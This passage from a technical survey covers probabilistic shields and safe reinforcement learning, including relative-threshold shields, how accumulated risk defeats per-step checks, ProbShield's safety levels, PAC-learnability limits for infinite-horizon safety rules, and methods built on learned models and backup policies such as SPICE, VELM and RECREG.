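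### The first probabilistic shields

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, used these probabilities to decide which actions to block. For each action a, their shield looks up v(a), the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking a. If v* is the lowest of these values in the current state, the shield permits a when

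δ · v(a) ≤ v*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything.

Jansen and colleagues made the threshold relative because in some states every action is risky, and an absolute threshold could block them all. The relative rule always permits at least the safest action. But if some action has no risk, v* is 0, and the shield blocks every action with even a tiny risk unless δ is also 0.

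They tested the shield on Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse. The agent started without a model of its opponents, so they first estimated how ghosts and forklifts move by observing them in small arenas. They then left everything irrelevant to safety out of the model, such as which dots Pac-Man had already eaten. This reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They looked only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in an estimated model accumulate over longer horizons. The table shows averages over 300 training episodes.

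| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without | Games won with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped a great deal, but even in the easiest maze a ghost caught Pac-Man in 16 per cent of episodes. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to stop them from encircling him. In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16 to 71 per cent. In a later conference version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues report that shielded learning needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

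Neither version bounds the probability of failure over a whole run. The value v(a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after a, but the agent is not required to do so. The 2018 paper acknowledges that a sequence of bad choices may violate the requirement with high probability.

### How permitted risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-step example. An agent passes through states S0, S1, S2 and S3 to reach S4. In each state before S4, it can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The total risk over the four steps must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take B at most once.

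Suppose a shield permits an action whenever the agent can still keep the risk of failure from that point on within 0.1. In S0 the shield permits B, because the agent can take A from then on. The same reasoning applies in S1, S2 and S3 if the agent survives to reach them.

| Step | Risk the shield calculates for B | Total risk if the agent has taken B every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
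| 3 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.344 |

The total is 1 − 0.9⁴, more than three times the limit. Every calculation in the middle column is correct, but each is conditional on the agent having survived so far, so it leaves out the risk the agent has already taken.

Könighofer and colleagues describe three policies for the shield in S1. The first permits B regardless of the past, which is the rule just described. The second permits B only if the agent took A in S0, which keeps the total risk within the limit. They consider shields of this kind conservative and hard to compute, because these shields count past risks even when nothing went wrong. The third forbids B altogether, which is also safe here, but in other environments this approach can block every action even though safe policies exist. Könighofer and colleagues choose the first policy because it leaves the agent the most freedom and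 is easy to calculate. However, ε then limits the risk the agent can still achieve after each action, while the risk it actually runs over an episode may be much higher.

Their second drone demonstration uses such shields. The drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building. On each move, the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course, in a direction that varies from cell to cell. The shields look 20 steps ahead, with ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Training lasted about 400,000 steps.

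Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap with a relatively high risk of a crash. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With ε at 0, it flew all the way round them and earned a lower final reward. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes during training, as expected. The two agents allowed some risk also learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed none. This is one small grid, but it shows that ruling out the last few per cent of risk can noticeably reduce performance.

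### Risks on paths the agent didn't take

Keeping a record of past risks solves the four-step example, where there is only one way to survive, but even a complete record is not enough when a run can branch. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a small environment. The first action leads to one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. Each room offers a safe action and one that certainly fails, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5.

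A policy that fails in one room and is safe in the other has a total risk of 0.5, which is allowed. A policy that fails in both has a risk of 1. Suppose the agent is in room 1 and proposes the failing action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a policy that may be acceptable. If the shield permits it, it must block the failing action in room 2, which interferes with the policy that fails only in room 2 and is also acceptable. The shield's decision can depend only on the path the agent actually took, not on what the agent would have done in the other room. No shield can therefore both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. This conflict doesn't arise with absolute safety, because each path has to be safe by itself.

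Heck and colleagues examine two simple compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all other paths, so it permits the failing action in both rooms, and the total risk can reach 1. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths, so it blocks the failing action in both rooms, which is safe but leaves the permitted risk unused. On their benchmarks, the pessimistic shield was overly conservative, like the strict shield.

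They also propose building a shield from the agent's own behaviour. At first it permits only the safest actions. After each episode it checks the choices it blocked, one at a time, and permits a choice from then on if the worst policy this would allow still meets the limit. In the two-room example, whichever failing action comes up first is permitted, and the other never is. The shield must not update until the episode ends, because otherwise it would permit the failing action in room 1 on runs that go there and in room 2 on the others, and the risk would be 1 again.

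In an experiment on managing a device's power supply, an agent trained only for reward failed with probability 0.479. With the limit on failure probability set at 0.05, a variant of the δ-shield blocked nothing, so the agent failed just as often. The strict shield prevented all failures but permitted only 77 per cent of the agent's choices. The shield that learned between episodes permitted 84 per cent, with a failure probability of 0.047.

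### Dividing the risk among successor states

Another solution is to make the agent declare in advance where it intends to take its risks. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method known as ProbShield. It adds a number q to each state, called the safety level, which is the highest probability of failure the agent may still incur from there. The agent starts with q = ε. At every step it chooses an action a and also a level α(s′) for each state s′ that might come next. The choice must meet two conditions:

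- Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q, so that the average of the new levels doesn't exceed the current one.
- α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′, where β(s′) is the lowest probability of ever failing from s′. A failure state therefore always has level 1.

In the four-step example, the agent starts at level 0.1. If it takes B, it fails with probability 0.1 and reaches S1 with probability 0.9, so the first condition is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × α(S1) ≤ 0.1. α(S1) must therefore be 0, so the agent can't take B again. If it takes A instead, it keeps its level of 0.1 and can take B later. In the two-room example, the agent can assign level 1 to one room and 0 to the other, or 0.5 to each, but it must decide before it knows which room it will enter.

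Induction on h shows that from any state with level q, the agent fails within h steps with probability at most q. For h = 0 this holds because failure states have level 1. If it holds for h − 1 steps, then the probability of failing within h steps is at most the average of the levels α(s′), which the first condition keeps at or below q. Since this is true for every h, the probability of ever failing is also at most q. As with the strict shield, the guarantee holds however the agent chooses, including during training.

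Goodall and colleagues describe a simpler rule that wastes some of the allowed risk. It subtracts the risk of each action from a running budget and carries the rest forward, whatever happens next. Suppose the limit in the four-step example is 0.19, exactly the risk of taking B twice. Under this rule, 0.09 remains after the first B, which is too little for a second. ProbShield assigns no more risk than it must to the branch where the agent has already failed, so the agent can set α(S1) to 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1 and take B again.

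The agent can also take more risk in the states where risk brings the most reward. In an example from the tutorial, an action leads to s₁ with probability 0.1 and to s₂ with probability 0.9, and the limit is 0.5. Giving s₁ level 1 leaves at most 0.44 for s₂, while giving it level 0 leaves up to 0.56. When a risky action in s₂ earns a reward of 1,000, the best policy gives s₁ level 0 and takes that action with probability 0.56. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit.

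In practice β is approximated, and the approximation must not be lower than the true value. The recursion for xₕ approaches β from below, so stopping it early gives values that are too low and may set a risk level for the agent that no policy can achieve. ProbShield therefore uses a version of the calculation that also produces an upper bound.

Unlike a strict shield, ProbShield also needs the probability of each outcome, at least in the part of the environment that matters for safety. If B's true probability of failure is 0.2, an agent with a limit of 0.1 takes twice the permitted risk without breaking any of the shield's rules.

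### Limits on expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits a cost instead of a probability. A constrained MDP adds a cost function C(s, a), a discount factor γ_c for costs and a budget d. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

E[ Σ over t of γ_cᵗ · C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

A limit on the probability of failure is a special case of a limit on expected cost. If the cost is 1 on the step where the agent first fails and 0 on every other step, and γ_c is 1, then the expected cost equals the probability of failure.

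Other settings give weaker guarantees. With γ_c = 0.99, a failure at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a budget of 0.01 permits such failures in about 7 per cent of runs. Without discounting, if every collision has a cost of 1, a budget of 1 allows one collision in every run, or 100 collisions in one run out of a hundred. A budget well below 1 does limit the probability of any collision, since each run with a collision has a cost of at least 1, but a budget of 1 or more does not.

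Linear programming solves constrained MDPs exactly, but Goodall and colleagues report that it becomes intractable somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states. A popular alternative is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the excess cost from the reward. The learner alternates between improving its policy for the current λ and updating

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (expected cost − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises only after the policy has exceeded its budget, so the method learns the limit by breaking it. Goodall and colleagues note that violations during training are often high, with the policy moving back and forth across the limit.

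Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProbShield with a Lagrangian method and with Constrained Policy Optimization, which builds the constraint into each policy update. The tasks were a data buffer, four gridworlds and a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states, and the allowed probability of failure ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. ProbShield stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than the other two methods. It learned more slowly than an agent without any safety constraint, especially where the only safe route was a long detour. ProbShield had one advantage in this comparison, since it received the safety-relevant part of the model while the other two methods had to learn from experience.

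### Risk per episode and risk over training

All these limits apply to a single episode, but training takes thousands. Suppose the limit is 0.01 per episode and an agent fails with exactly that probability in each of 10,000 episodes. It meets the limit every time, yet the expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the episodes are independent, the chance of no failures during training is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

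Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is. Dropping a hundred packages may be acceptable in learning a good delivery policy, but crashing a hundred drones probably isn't. SafeMDP's theorem, by contrast, applies its ε to the whole of exploration, so a bound of 0.01 means at least a 99 per cent chance of no failures.

An engineer can limit the risk of failure over the whole of training by dividing that limit among the episodes. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities for each episode, whether or not the episodes are independent. Setting ε to one in a million for each episode is therefore enough to keep the risk over 10,000 episodes to at most 1 per cent. At that level, the accuracy of the model matters more than the method. If the engineers leave out of the model a fault that occurs once in 100,000 episodes and always causes a failure,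 that fault alone makes the risk per episode ten times the limit.

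## What cannot be learned from samples alone, 2021 to 2024

ProbShield requires the transition probabilities. An engineer who doesn't know them could let the agent collect data in a simulator and learn a safe policy from it. But no finite amount of data can guarantee that a learner has found a policy close to the best at keeping a rule such as "never reach the failure state q", even though one finite run that reaches q is enough to prove that the agent broke the rule.

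The two facts are compatible because a bad prefix shows a safety violation only in the run that contains it. The quality of a policy depends on every run it could produce, including runs with events that never occurred in the data.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, made the second fact precise. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning standard, introduced in 1984, in which the user chooses an accuracy κ and a failure probability δ. (Most papers call the accuracy ε, but this report uses ε for the risk bound.) A learner meets the standard if, after N sampled transitions, it has probability at least 1 − δ of producing a policy whose chance of satisfying the requirement is within κ of the best achievable.

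N can depend on κ, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but in this paper it can grow at most polynomially with 1/κ, 1/δ and those numbers. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them and so couldn't tell when it had enough data.

Only the final policy counts. The learner may break the rule any number of times while collecting data, and may restart whenever it likes.

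Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that, for some fixed horizon H, the first H labels of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. Both "no collision in the first 100 steps" and "no collision ever" are safety properties, but only the first is finitary. Every violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps, but there may be no upper limit on that number. Even a rule with a deadline may not be finitary. The ten-step rescue rule isn't if people can fall into the water at any time.

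### Two environments that differ in a rare transition

The proof uses two environments with three states each. The agent starts in state g, where it has two actions. State h is harmless, state q is a failure, and the agent cannot leave either one.

| | Action a₁ in g | Action a₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | leads to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g | leads to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g |
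| Second environment | leads to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g | leads to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g |

In the first environment, an agent that always takes a₁ avoids q forever with probability 1, but an agent that always takes a₂ eventually enters q with probability 1, however small p is, because it repeats a₂ until it leaves g. In the second environment, the actions swap roles.

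A learner can tell the environments apart only by seeing a transition out of g. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 samples, the chance of seeing one is at most 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the agent stays in g throughout the data, whichever action it takes.

Both actions leave g with the same probability, so the agent eventually leaves under any policy. The action it takes when it leaves leads to h in one environment and to q in the other, so a policy's chances of avoiding q in the two environments add up to 1. Therefore, if κ is below one half, no policy is near-optimal in both.

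Without a transition out of g, the learner's data look the same in both environments, so in at least one of them its chance of choosing a near-optimal policy is at most one half. Its chance of failing there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be no more than δ, the number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 1.6 million samples if p is 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 billion if p is 10⁻⁹. No sample size N fixed in advance is large enough for every p.

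To extend the proof to other formulas, Yang and colleagues change the labels and replace some states with short chains. Under the ward rule, for example, a robot can stay in an empty corridor forever without breaking the rule, but after any number of steps it could still touch waste and then enter the ward. Giving g and h the label ∅, and replacing q with the sequence {waste} {ward}, turns the ward rule into "never reach q". Every safety formula that isn't finitary has a loop like this, which can repeat forever without a violation but always leaves one possible.

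*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved a weaker result at about the same time. It used one specification as a counterexample to show that no PAC algorithm works for the whole class of safety specifications. This left open the possibility that some other safety rules with no fixed horizon are learnable, which the theorem of Yang and colleagues rules out. The safety specifications in the framework are also all invariants.

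Alur and colleagues help explain the difficulty with a property called robustness. An objective is robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is nearly the best in the real environment. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety over an infinite horizon isn't, because a tiny error in an action's risk per step can change the long-run chance of survival from 1 to 0.

### Why a horizon of 100 steps helps

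Suppose the agent only has to avoid q for its first 100 steps. At p = 10⁻⁶, the worse action reaches q within those steps with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴, and the better action never reaches it. A learner with κ = 0.01 can therefore choose either action without any data.

The actions differ by more than 0.01 only if p is above about 10⁻⁴. In that case, 23,000 samples taken in g have an over 90 per cent chance of including at least one transition out of g. The same N therefore works for every p, as PAC learning requires.

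For any finitary formula, Yang and colleagues pair the environment with an automaton for the formula, give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and apply an existing PAC algorithm for finite horizons. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with the horizon and the size of the environment, though the automaton can be very large for a long formula.

The learner may still not know which action leads to q. The worse action has a 63 per cent chance of reaching q at least once over 10,000 missions of 100 steps each. A short horizon makes the problem learnable because the requirement then excludes such long-run risks.

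### Fifteen algorithms on the same problem

Yang and colleagues also tested whether practical algorithms need more data when p is small. They tested 15 algorithms, combining five ways of turning LTL formulas into rewards with three standard learning methods. The task was to eventually reach h, which in these environments amounts to never reaching q, because the agent leaves g with probability 1.

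They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and N from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each algorithm produced a policy within 0.1 of the best. In the results they plotted in detail, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as N increased, but the smaller p was, the larger N had to be before the rate rose. The other algorithms and a gridworld task gave similar results.

They say the number of samples required grows exponentially, but the proof's lower bound grows only about as fast as 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001 with δ = 0.1. The experiments confirm that the amount of data these algorithms need depends on a number the user doesn't know. They can't prove an impossibility, and even the smallest p they test is large for a rare fault.

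### Actions that nobody has tried

An agent that must also stay safe while it collects data faces a separate problem. As García and Fernández pointed out, it cannot avoid bad states without outside knowledge, a claim that has a short proof.

Suppose an agent knows beforehand the results of a set K of state-action pairs. If its probability of ever failing is at most ε in every environment consistent with that knowledge, then its probability of ever trying a pair outside K is also at most ε in each of them. Any such environment has a counterpart that is identical except that every pair outside K leads straight to failure. Until the agent tries a pair outside K, its data have the same distribution in both environments, so it is equally likely to try one in either. Trying one in the counterpart means failing, so the probability of trying one is at most ε in both.

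With ε = 0, the agent never tries anything new. If K is empty, no learner can meet the requirement for any ε below 1, because its first action is outside K.

This argument holds even without rare transitions. In a deterministic environment, a single trial would reveal everything about an action, but that trial may be the accident. A simulator that can be restarted at will makes trials harmless, but it doesn't reveal transitions that are too rare to appear. A guarantee for the trained policy also need not cover training. *SPoRt* (2025) notes that methods that build rewards from LTL formulas guarantee, under certain conditions, that the final policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, but guarantee nothing during training.

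PAC algorithms can even make exploration more dangerous. The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) treats every action the agent has not yet tried often enough as if it led to permanent success. The agent therefore seeks out unknown actions, which is efficient in a simulator but unsafe on a real robot.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) measured how often agents entered unsafe states while exploring a gridworld. R-Max, which is optimistic about rewards, entered an average of 5,016 unsafe states. MBIE, which also directs its exploration, entered 85, and an agent that sometimes acted at random entered 915. The paper's own algorithm entered none, but it used prior knowledge about which state-action pairs behave alike to judge actions before trying them.

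Giving an agent unlimited time to learn doesn't solve the problem either. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an agent certain to approach optimal behaviour eventually in every environment has to keep exploring, and that in a sufficiently dangerous environment it ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

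Several kinds of prior knowledge restore a guarantee, but few of them help with both rare transitions and untried actions.

| Known beforehand | Can the agent learn despite rare transitions? | Can it try new actions safely? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | Yes, because very rare transitions hardly matter within the horizon | No, because one step can be enough to fail |
| Lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities | Yes, because a transition that never appears in enough trials probably doesn't exist | No, because the trials themselves may fail |
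| Bound on the recurrence time | Yes, because runs of a known length show the long-run behaviour | No, for the same reason |
| Transition graph | Yes, if some policy is absolutely safe | Yes, from a safe start, because the agent can rule out failure before acting |
| Smoothness | Only if rare jumps are also excluded | Yes, from a safe start, because known states limit how bad their neighbours can be |

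**A lower bound on probabilities.** If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the chance of not seeing a given transition in 4,603 trials is at most 1 per cent. With a bound of 10⁻⁶, reaching the same confidence takes 4.6 million trials. A fault rarer than the bound invalidates the guarantee.

A known transition graph shows which transitions have a probability above zero, but not how likely they are. In the example, it shows that one action can never reach q, so the agent needs no samples to learn this. A strict shield uses the knowledge in this graph.

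If every action carries some risk, knowing the graph isn't enough. Suppose both actions leave g with probability p, but one then leads to h nine times in ten and the other leads to q just as often. Both environments now have the same graph, and the learner again has to wait for a transition out of g. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) assumes a known graph for environments with several agents, and its implementation adds a lower bound of 10⁻⁵ on the probabilities.

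**A bounded recurrence time.** In some groups of states, every state can be reached from every other, and a run that enters the group can never leave. Perez and colleagues define the recurrence time T as the smallest number of steps in which, with probability at least 1 − κ, a run visits every state of such a group twice. By then, the run has visited every state that it will keep visiting forever. In an environment with several policies, T is the largest value for any deterministic memoryless policy. In the two-action example with p = 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.05, T is about 3 million, so assuming that T is at most 1,000 rules out this case.

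Their algorithm repeatedly runs its current best policy for T steps and restarts. With probability at least 1 − δ, its final policy is within 6κ of the best, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the size of the environment. That number can still be very large. For one gridworld with 12 states after pairing with the automaton, four actions and a T of 19, the formula requires about 71 million samples for each state-action pair when κ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. The program took 40 minutes and found an optimal policy in every run that Perez and colleagues observed, so they suspected that far fewer samples would be enough.

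A lower bound on probabilities also gives a bound on T, but a very loose one. In that gridworld, where the least likely result of a move has probability 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps.

SafeMDP uses smoothness to estimate whether a state is safe before visiting it. Smoothness alone doesn't rule out rare events, since a smooth environment can still have a one-in-a-million chance of jumping to failure from every state. Wendl and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that the only randomness is normally distributed noise added to smooth dynamics.

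Other kinds of knowledge can justify trying a new action. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) starts from a safe set and a list of possible results for each action, and tests unknown actions the same way a strict shield does.

Work on constrained MDPs often starts from a known safe policy instead. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption necessary because the agent initially knows nothing about the environment. The safe policy's expected cost must be strictly below the budget, which leaves room for some exploration in each episode. "Zero violation" here refers only to the expected cost, not to individual accidents. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers the case where no safe policy is known. The agent then spends an initial phase finding one, and the total violation is provably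 at most the length of that phase times the largest possible violation per episode.

### Objectives with a fading future

Another option is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, generalised the finite-horizon result to objectives that give each run a score. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every κ > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within κ of each other. They proved that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable if only the number of samples matters. If the learner's computations must also be finite, it suffices that a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy.

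Discounted reward meets the condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards after the first 917 steps add less than 0.01 to the total. "Never reach q" does not meet it, because two runs can share their first H steps and still score differently. A run that reaches q just after step H scores 0, and one that never reaches q scores 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

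This result covers, among other objectives, a variant of LTL in which each "always" or "eventually" expires after a random time. Such a rule is learnable because late violations count for little, as they do with discounted costs. Alur and colleagues proved a related limit, that for any discounted reward fixed without knowing the transition probabilities, some environment has a highest-reward policy that isn't the best at the original task.

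### Guarantees without a known stopping point

Later work weakens the guarantee instead of the objective. Yang's doctoral thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (2025), proposes approximating an unlearnable objective by a sequence of learnable ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) keep the original objective and have the learner guess the smallest transition probability. Their method is for reaching a goal, but they note that LTL objectives in general can be reduced to this problem.

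In stage k, the learner assumes that the smallest probability is 1/2ᵏ and also uses 1/2ᵏ as its accuracy and its failure probability. If the true minimum is 10⁻⁶, this assumption is low enough from stage 20 onwards. The failure probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The accuracy eventually becomes finer than the gap between the best simple policies and the rest, so from some stage on the learner produces only optimal policies. This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, because the learner can never tell whether it has reached that stage.

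Checking a finished policy runs into the same obstacle. A return policy, for example, should bring the robot home with probability 1. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, studied certificates for such claims. A certificate gives each state a non-negative number that must fall on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the robot arrives. They proved that no sample size based only on δ and the numbers of states and actions is enough to learn such a certificate, or even to check one that is supplied, because the only transition towards home may be too rare to appear. If a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities is known, a learner can again find a correct certificate with high probability.

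## Safety from learned models and backup policies, 2020 to 2026

A shield requires a model of where actions may lead, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment lacks. From 2020 onwards, several groups let the agent estimate this model, or the risk itself, from its own experience and built the shield from the estimate. Such a shield improves as the agent learns, but it is least reliable at the start, when the agent has the least experience.

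### Learning the model behind the shield

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, compare their agent to a trainee pilot who lifts a helicopter slightly off the ground and lands it again many times before flying further. The agent starts with a rough belief about what its actions do and can read the labels of nearby states. It estimates transition probabilities by counting the results of its actions, then computes for each action the highest probability of a violation within the next few steps. It may not take an action if this probability reaches a critical level. In unfamiliar states the agent may choose only the safest actions and looks ahead as far as it can observe. As a state becomes familiar, more actions become available and the lookahead shrinks to one step.

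The theory guarantees only that learning converges. In one test, a robot had to cross a slippery bridge between unsafe cells, starting with a model in which the robot never slipped. None of its 500 training episodes ended in an unsafe cell, compared with 36 per cent without protection. In Pac-Man, ghosts caught the protected agent in 11 per cent of 20,000 episodes, compared with 53 per cent without protection.

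*Recovery RL* (2020) introduced separate policies for the task and for safety, a split that later methods kept. The task policy pursues only the reward, and the recovery policy takes over when a violation is likely. The agent learns which zones are dangerous from data collected before training, which must already contain violations. In six simulated tasks, the method traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods, but it does not bound the probability of a violation.

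*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) uses an idea from program verification, the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. The paper's method, SPICE, learns a model that predicts one step ahead and approximates it near the current state with linear equations and an error margin. It then works backwards from the requirement that the next H steps be safe to a condition on the next H actions.

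In their example, a car at speed 0.9 must not exceed speed 1. An acceleration of a changes the speed by 0.1a per step, give or take 0.01. For two steps the condition is

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

If the policy proposes a₀ = 1 and accelerations can't be negative, the shield substitutes 0.8, the closest value that leaves a safe second action. On ten control tasks, SPICE had 89 per cent fewer violations during training than Constrained Policy Optimization, but it still had more than a thousand on each of three tasks.

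One weakness of SPICE is its short horizon. It normally looks five steps ahead, so it would let the turbine reach fuel 0.9 and humming 1.0, where the agent can delay the fatal transition until the sixth step but cannot avoid it.

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, extended the check to the whole task. Their method, VELM, searches for short formulas (sums, products, sines and the like) that fit the observed transitions. It then fits a simple controller that imitates the neural policy, and a verifier computes a region containing every state this controller can reach under the formulas. If the whole region is safe, the neural policy may act as long as its next state stays inside, and otherwise the simple controller acts. Over ten tasks, VELM had 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. It also interfered less.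 On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, its shield replaced 12 per cent of actions, compared with 81 per cent for SPICE's.

SPICE and VELM give the same form of guarantee. If the true next state falls outside the model's error margin with probability at most δ_M at each step, the agent is safe at step t with probability at least (1 − δ_M)ᵗ. SPICE's theorem covers only its short horizon. With δ_M = 0.001, the bound is 99.5 per cent after five steps and 37 per cent after 1,000.

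The agent is not given the value of δ_M. Wang and Zhu set the error margin to the largest error in the data so far, but a rare event can produce a larger one. Both papers exclude the first policy from the guarantee, because the agent has no model yet and acts at random without a shield. Both papers' formulas for the required model accuracy are also far too lenient. For a 1 per cent risk over five steps, Anderson and colleagues' formula allows a δ_M as high as 0.98, but their theorem requires about 0.002.

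Goodall and Belardinelli's *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a neural world model for agents that see only camera images. The model compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The program checks an action by simulating what may follow it in the model. They extended the approach in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), and used Gaussian processes as the learned dynamics in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). Guarantees for simulated checks hold only once the learned dynamics are accurate enough, so they don't cover the period when the agent is still learning the dynamics.

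### Learning only the backup policy

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a 2025 conference, Pedram Rabiee and Amirsaeid Safari avoided all violations during training by learning a backup policy rather than the model, which was fixed and known.

The designer supplies the equations of motion, which must be deterministic, and one or more backup sets. A backup set is a small safe region, usually around a resting point, with a controller that can hold the system there forever. At every moment the program simulates each backup policy from the current state for a fixed time. If one of the simulated paths stays safe and ends in a backup set, the current state belongs to the safe set, because the agent can follow that path. A filter then picks, from the controls that keep the system in the safe set, the one closest to the learner's choice. It includes a margin for what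 might happen between the simulated instants.

Hand-designed controllers tend to be cautious, which makes the certified region small. Rabiee and Safari therefore train a neural network as an additional backup policy. Even an untrained network does no harm, because the program relies on it only in states where simulation shows that it succeeds. Unlike errors in a learned model, which can make the agent unsafe, errors in a learned backup policy make it too cautious.

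The experiment used a pendulum with limited torque and two backup sets, one with the pendulum upright and one with it horizontal. The reward was highest at an angle of about 46 degrees, which neither hand-designed controller could certify. After 100 episodes of training, the network had enlarged the certified region enough to include that angle. The agent earned more reward than one that used only the two hand-designed controllers. Neither agent violated the constraints, while an unprotected learner did so repeatedly. The guarantee holds only if the shield's equations are exact and the agent starts inside the certified region. Because the simulated pendulum followed the same equations that the shield used, the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a wrong model.

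### RECREG: two policies and one test

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026) combines a learned backup policy with the monitor automaton, so it applies to every regular safety property. Both of its policies work on the product of environment and monitor, which gives them whatever information about the past the property requires.

The task policy maximises reward, while the backup policy minimises the probability of ever reaching a failure pair. RECREG trains the backup policy by assigning a cost of 1 to failure pairs and discounting only after a failure has occurred, so late failures count as much as early ones.

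Write b(s) for the probability of ever failing if the agent follows the backup policy from s, and b(s, a) for the same probability if it takes action a first. At step t the task policy proposes an action a, and the shield accepts it if

b(s, a) < ε_t.

Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The step-wise limits ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … must add up to no more than the overall risk bound ε. For an episode of known length T, each limit can be ε/T. For an unlimited run, the paper suggests

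ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²),

which adds up to exactly ε. This series is generous at first and soon becomes very strict. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.030 at the first step, 0.0003 at the tenth and 0.000003 at the hundredth.

Recovery RL uses a similar test, but it estimates the risk of the task and backup policies combined. A harmless action can therefore look dangerous because of what an unsafe task policy might do next. RECREG estimates the risk if the backup policy takes over, so the set of acceptable actions grows as that policy improves.

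RECREG also treats rejected actions differently, setting their value to zero instead of crediting the learner with what the replacement action earned. As long as no reward is negative, an unsafe action can then never be valued above a safe one. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the learned values converge to the best achievable under the step-wise limits.

The method has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains b(s, a):

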